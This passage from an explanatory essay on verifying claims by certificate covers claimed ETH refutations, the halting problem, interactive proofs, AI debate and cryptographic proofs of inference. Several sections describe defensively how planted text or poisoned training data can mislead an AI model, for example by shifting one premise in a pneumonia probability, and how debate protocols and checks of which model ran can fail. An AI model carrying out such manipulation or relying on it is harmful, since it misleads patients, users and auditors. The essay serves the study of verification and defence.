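The exponent grows slightly more slowly than n, so for every fixed c it falls below cn once n is large enough. Simpler proofs followed quickly. By late November, Mazor and Pass had an elementary 18-page proof, as John D. Cook reports in *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026).

A complete record of an algorithm's run can serve as a certificate. A checker confirms each step and accepts if the run ends with "unsatisfiable". This works only if the algorithm is deterministic, meaning it makes no random choices. A randomized algorithm might occasionally miss a solution, and an adversary could search for random choices that make it do so and submit the record of that run.

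The abstract of Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) describes its algorithm as deterministic, and Dias and Lima's *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (2026) describes OpenAI's the same way. Both algorithms count a formula's solutions, so a count of zero means the formula is unsatisfiable. Every unsatisfiable 3-SAT formula therefore has a certificate that is shorter than exponential in n.

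Fortnow also mentions a consequence beyond SAT. If a simple kind of computer can check a certificate for "yes" in T steps, then a deterministic algorithm can settle the question in time slightly less than exponential in T, and the record of its run also certifies a "no".

Such a certificate has little use, though, because reading it takes about as long as solving the problem. A user might as well run the algorithm and rely on the Lean proof that the algorithm works.

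The lower bounds for resolution still hold, because neither Haken's proof nor the one for random formulas assumes ETH. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) argues that the refutations make such unconditional results more important. Resolution needs exponentially many steps on random formulas and the new algorithms need fewer, so no efficient translation can turn the algorithms' runs into resolution proofs.

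A small example from Dias and Lima shows how one of OpenAI's methods goes beyond resolution. The formula has two clauses, (x or y) and (y or z), and five solutions. Because the clauses share y, a program can't count the solutions to each separately and multiply. The method replaces y in the second clause with the blend (1 − T)y + Tz, where T is a number it can vary. The count then becomes 5 − 2T. At T = 1, the second clause involves only z, so the two parts separate and the count is 3 × 1 = 3. The method also computes the slope there, −2, and extends the line back to T = 0 to get the correct count of 5. A checker for such a run would have to verify arithmetic on polynomials, which an LRAT checker can't do.

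### Too large to matter in practice

The improvement over trying every assignment starts only with formulas too large for anyone to write down. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, computed from the settings in OpenAI's paper that the better of its two algorithms tries every assignment unless the formula has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. The observable universe contains roughly 2²⁶⁶ atoms. Dias and Lima found that, for formulas with a limited number of clauses per variable, OpenAI's proof guarantees no improvement until the number of variables and clauses has more than a billion binary digits.

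In *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, Majdoddin (2026) estimated how large a formula must be before Anthropic's algorithm overtakes the best earlier ones. For counting solutions of formulas with as many clauses as variables, improvements lowered the threshold from about 2³³⁸⁵⁸ clauses to 2⁴²⁰. For 3-SAT in general, the threshold is still around 2^(8.6 billion) variables, and Majdoddin argues that no algorithm built on the same plan can be faster below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰. Any formula a company might have is far smaller than these thresholds, so its certificate is as long as it was before October.

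Theoretical expectations haven't changed much either. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) returns to a 1990 hypothesis that rules out running times of 2^(n^c) for any fixed c below 1, even 0.99. The new algorithms are consistent with this hypothesis, and many results that depended on ETH still hold with slightly weaker exponents.

OpenAI's bound doesn't help with many other problems, because translating them into SAT adds too many variables. Fortnow gives the example of the traveling salesman problem, which a delivery company would face if it wanted a certificate that no shorter route exists. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) explains the difficulty for problems whose solution has to form a connected network. A natural translation for n points uses about n log n variables. The exponent in OpenAI's bound is then larger than n,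 so the bound is worse than trying every subset of the points.

### Programs that never stop

Some kinds of claims about programs can't always be certified, even with certificates of unlimited length. The number of steps a program takes certifies that it stops, because a checker can run the program for that many steps. But for any sound checker, there are programs that never stop and have no certificate of this that the checker would accept.

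Suppose a checker accepted at least one certificate for every program that never stops, and none for any program that stops. We could then find out whether any program stops by running it while trying every possible string as a certificate, shortest first. Eventually either the program would stop or the checker would accept a string. This would solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936, so no such checker can exist.

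Security claims have the same difficulty. If a program never touches a certain private file and you add a last line that reads it, the new program reads the file exactly when the original would have stopped. If a checker had a certificate for every true claim that a program never reads the file, it would also have one for every program that never stops.

Real computers have limited memory, so in principle one could list every state a program can reach. Usually, though, the list would be far too long to check.

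Sound checkers that miss some true claims are still useful, because programmers usually have a reason to think their program is safe. Suppose a program has a counter that starts at 1 and grows by 2 each round, and the program stops when the counter equals 100. The statement "the counter is always odd" is a certificate that the program never stops. Finding such a statement can be difficult, but to check this one, the checker only has to confirm that 1 is odd, that adding 2 to an odd number gives an odd number, and that 100 isn't odd.

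If nobody finds a certificate, the supplier can rewrite the program more simply, or add a test before every file access that blocks access to the private file. The user can also accept a weaker claim, such as "the program doesn't read the file in its first million steps", which a checker can always settle by running the program for that many steps.

### Questions without a provable answer

A forecast such as "this supplier will go bankrupt within a year" can have a clear meaning, but the facts available today don't imply that it will or that it won't, so a sound checker has to reject both claims. A good track record is evidence of a forecaster's average accuracy, provided that new questions resemble the old ones. An adversary who plants a false report about one supplier makes that question unlike the old ones.

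Value judgments depend on priorities that somebody has to choose. Suppose a patient compares two clinics by price and distance. Clinic A scores 9 for price and 3 for distance, and clinic B scores 5 and 8. If price counts for 60% of the total, A wins with 6.6 to 6.2. If it counts for 50%, B wins with 6.5 to 6.0. A program can certify either result, but not the choice of 60% or 50%. Planted text that shifts this weight slightly can reverse the recommendation.

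A program can confirm that each quotation in a summary appears in the source, but not that the summary covers the important points, because that claim has no formal definition to check.

Careful checking of arguments in ordinary language has a related limit. Saldivar and Slivinski acknowledge that some errors produce no visible change for Theoria's judges to question. If "at most" is misread as "at least" at the start, every later step can still be correct. A word can also gradually change its meaning. An argument might begin with a patient who is "positive" on a test and end with one who is "positive" for the disease, without any step looking wrong.

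### A diagnosis, part by part

A medical answer usually mixes parts that a program can check with parts that it can't. Suppose a clinic's assistant concludes that a child weighing 20 kg probably has bacterial pneumonia, and recommends 280 mg of an antibiotic per dose. These figures are invented.

The assistant assumes that 10% of children with these symptoms have pneumonia. A blood test is positive for 90% of children who have it and 5% of those who don't. Out of 1,000 such children, 100 have pneumonia, and 90 of them test positive. Of the other 900, 45 also test positive. The probability of pneumonia after a positive test is therefore 90/135, or 67%.

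| Part of the answer | What a program can confirm | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The test was positive | The laboratory record contains this result | Whether the sample came from this child |
| The probability is 67% | The arithmetic | Whether 10%, 90% and 5% are right for this child |
| The guideline recommends this antibiotic | The quoted sentence is in the current version | Whether the guideline fits this case |
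| 280 mg is an allowed dose | 280 is below the limit of 15 mg per kg, which is 300 mg | Whether the recorded weight is right |
| The child has no known allergy to it | The record lists none | An allergy that nobody recorded |
| The child has pneumonia | Nothing | The diagnosis itself |
| Treatment should start today | Nothing | How to weigh side effects against delay |

These checks are worth having because a wrong dose can do serious harm and a dosage rule is easy to write down in advance. But even if every figure is right, a third of the children with this result don't have pneumonia. A sound checker can therefore accept only "given these figures, the probability of pneumonia is 67%", not "this child has pneumonia".

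An adversary would change a figure and leave the arithmetic alone. If planted text raises the assumed 10% to 40%, the same calculation gives 360/390, or 92%, and the certificate is still valid. Labelling premises by source helps because the clinic can then require that this figure come from its own statistics. The clinic should also label the diagnosis as the model's opinion.

### Asking the prover questions

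Interactive proofs can avoid the problem of length. The checker, usually called the verifier, asks the prover random questions and accepts a tiny chance of error. In 1990, Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan showed how to confirm the number of solutions to a formula this way. Shamir soon extended the method to every question that a computer can settle with a reasonable (polynomial) amount of memory.

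To apply the theorem to unsatisfiable formulas, the verifier turns the formula into a polynomial g that equals 1 for every solution and 0 for every other assignment of zeros and ones. Let n be the number of variables and d the highest power of any variable in g. All calculations use remainders after division by a prime p larger than 2ⁿ. If the formula is unsatisfiable, an honest prover always convinces the verifier. If it is satisfiable, any prover has at most an nd/p chance of convincing the verifier that it isn't.

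The formula "x or y" has three solutions, and its polynomial is x + y − xy. Suppose a cheating prover claims that the formula has none. The verifier asks for the sum of the polynomial over y = 0 and y = 1, with x left as a variable. The correct answer is x + 1, which gives 1 for x = 0 and 2 for x = 1, or 3 in total. To match the false claim, the prover must instead send a line whose values at x = 0 and x = 1 add up to 0, such as 2x − 1.

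The verifier now picks a random number r for x. The lines x + 1 and 2x − 1 agree only at x = 2, so unless r is 2, the cheat has to defend a false value for x = r. The verifier does the same with y in the next round. At the end, the verifier has a number for every variable and calculates g directly, which exposes the lie unless the cheat was lucky in one of the rounds.

With 100 variables and d = 20, a cheating prover's chance of success is below 10⁻²⁶, and the verifier needs only 100 short rounds. The theorem assumes that the prover can't predict the random numbers. A cheating prover that could predict them could choose lines that agree with the honest ones at those points.

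The method has two practical drawbacks. The honest prover may need exponential time, since it has to add up values over all the assignments. Czerner, Esparza and colleagues reduced this time by designing a protocol around the Davis–Putnam procedure, a classic solving method, so that the prover takes little longer than the procedure itself. But modern solvers are usually much faster than Davis–Putnam. A transcript also doesn't convince anyone who reads it later, because the two sides could have agreed on the "random" numbers in advance. Many cryptographic proofs solve this by computing the questions from the prover's own messages with a scrambling function. Anyone can then check the proof, as long as nobody can break the function.

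### Letting two provers argue

If two provers disagree about a long computation, the verifier can find the truth with very little work. The verifier asks both for the state of the computation halfway through. If they agree on it, the first disagreement is in the second half, and otherwise it is in the first. Repeating this narrows the disagreement to a single step, which the verifier can check. A computation with a trillion steps takes about 40 rounds. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) includes a protocol of this type for two competing servers that run an AI model. It finds the correct output as long as one of the two is honest.

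In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debates between AI models, judged by a person. Each model tries to expose flaws in the other's argument, and the debate narrows to a point small enough for the judge to decide. In theory, if both sides play perfectly, such debates can settle the same broad class of questions as Shamir's interactive proofs.

One objection is that a dishonest debater can build an argument so convoluted that finding its flaw takes far more work than writing it. In 2025, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras described a protocol in which an honest debater needs about as much computing power as its opponent. They had to assume the answer is stable, meaning roughly that it doesn't depend on tiny differences in the estimated probabilities of the intermediate claims.

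Debate could extend checking to arguments that nobody can formalize, but its guarantees depend on two assumptions: the judge decides the final small question correctly, and at least one debater argues for the truth. Manipulation can make both assumptions false. If both models read the same poisoned document, they may both fail to challenge its false premise. In the pneumonia example, a debate might end with the question of whether 10% is the right figure for this child, and the judge may not know.

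### Proving which model ran

A company that uses a model over the internet can't see what happens on the provider's computers. The provider might substitute a cheaper model, or an intruder might change the output. A proof of inference is a cryptographic certificate for the claim

y = M(x),

where M is a specific model, x the complete input and y the output. It doesn't require any translation into logic, so it works for forecasts, diagnoses and summaries too.

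Full proofs take hundreds of seconds per query for models with billions of parameters, according to Anchuri and colleagues. Their own method reduces the time to produce a proof from minutes to milliseconds, but the proofs are moderately larger and have weaker soundness. The provider first commits to a record of all the intermediate values, in a way that makes later changes detectable. It then reveals a few of these values, along randomly chosen paths from the output back to the input, and the user checks them. In tests on an image classifier and Llama-2-7B, a language model from 2023, several natural ways of faking the record failed.

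The weaker soundness is acceptable against a provider that cheats all the time. If each check had a 5% chance of exposing a substituted model, 100 checks would have a 99.4% chance of exposing it. An adversary who interferes with a single important answer would still escape detection 95% of the time. Anchuri and colleagues recommend the method for audits, for services with many repeated queries, and for providers that would face penalties if caught.

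Even a perfect proof of inference doesn't show that the answer is true. If x contains planted text, M(x) is whatever the misled model writes, and the proof is still valid. The same is true if somebody poisoned the training data, because M is then the poisoned model. In the earlier laboratory example, the proof would confirm that the approved model read the document with the false sentence about Dana's safety course and answered that Dana may enter.

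The proof is more useful after something has gone wrong. It ties the answer to one exact input, so if the company keeps that input, an investigator can find the planted sentence and rule out a substituted model as the cause.
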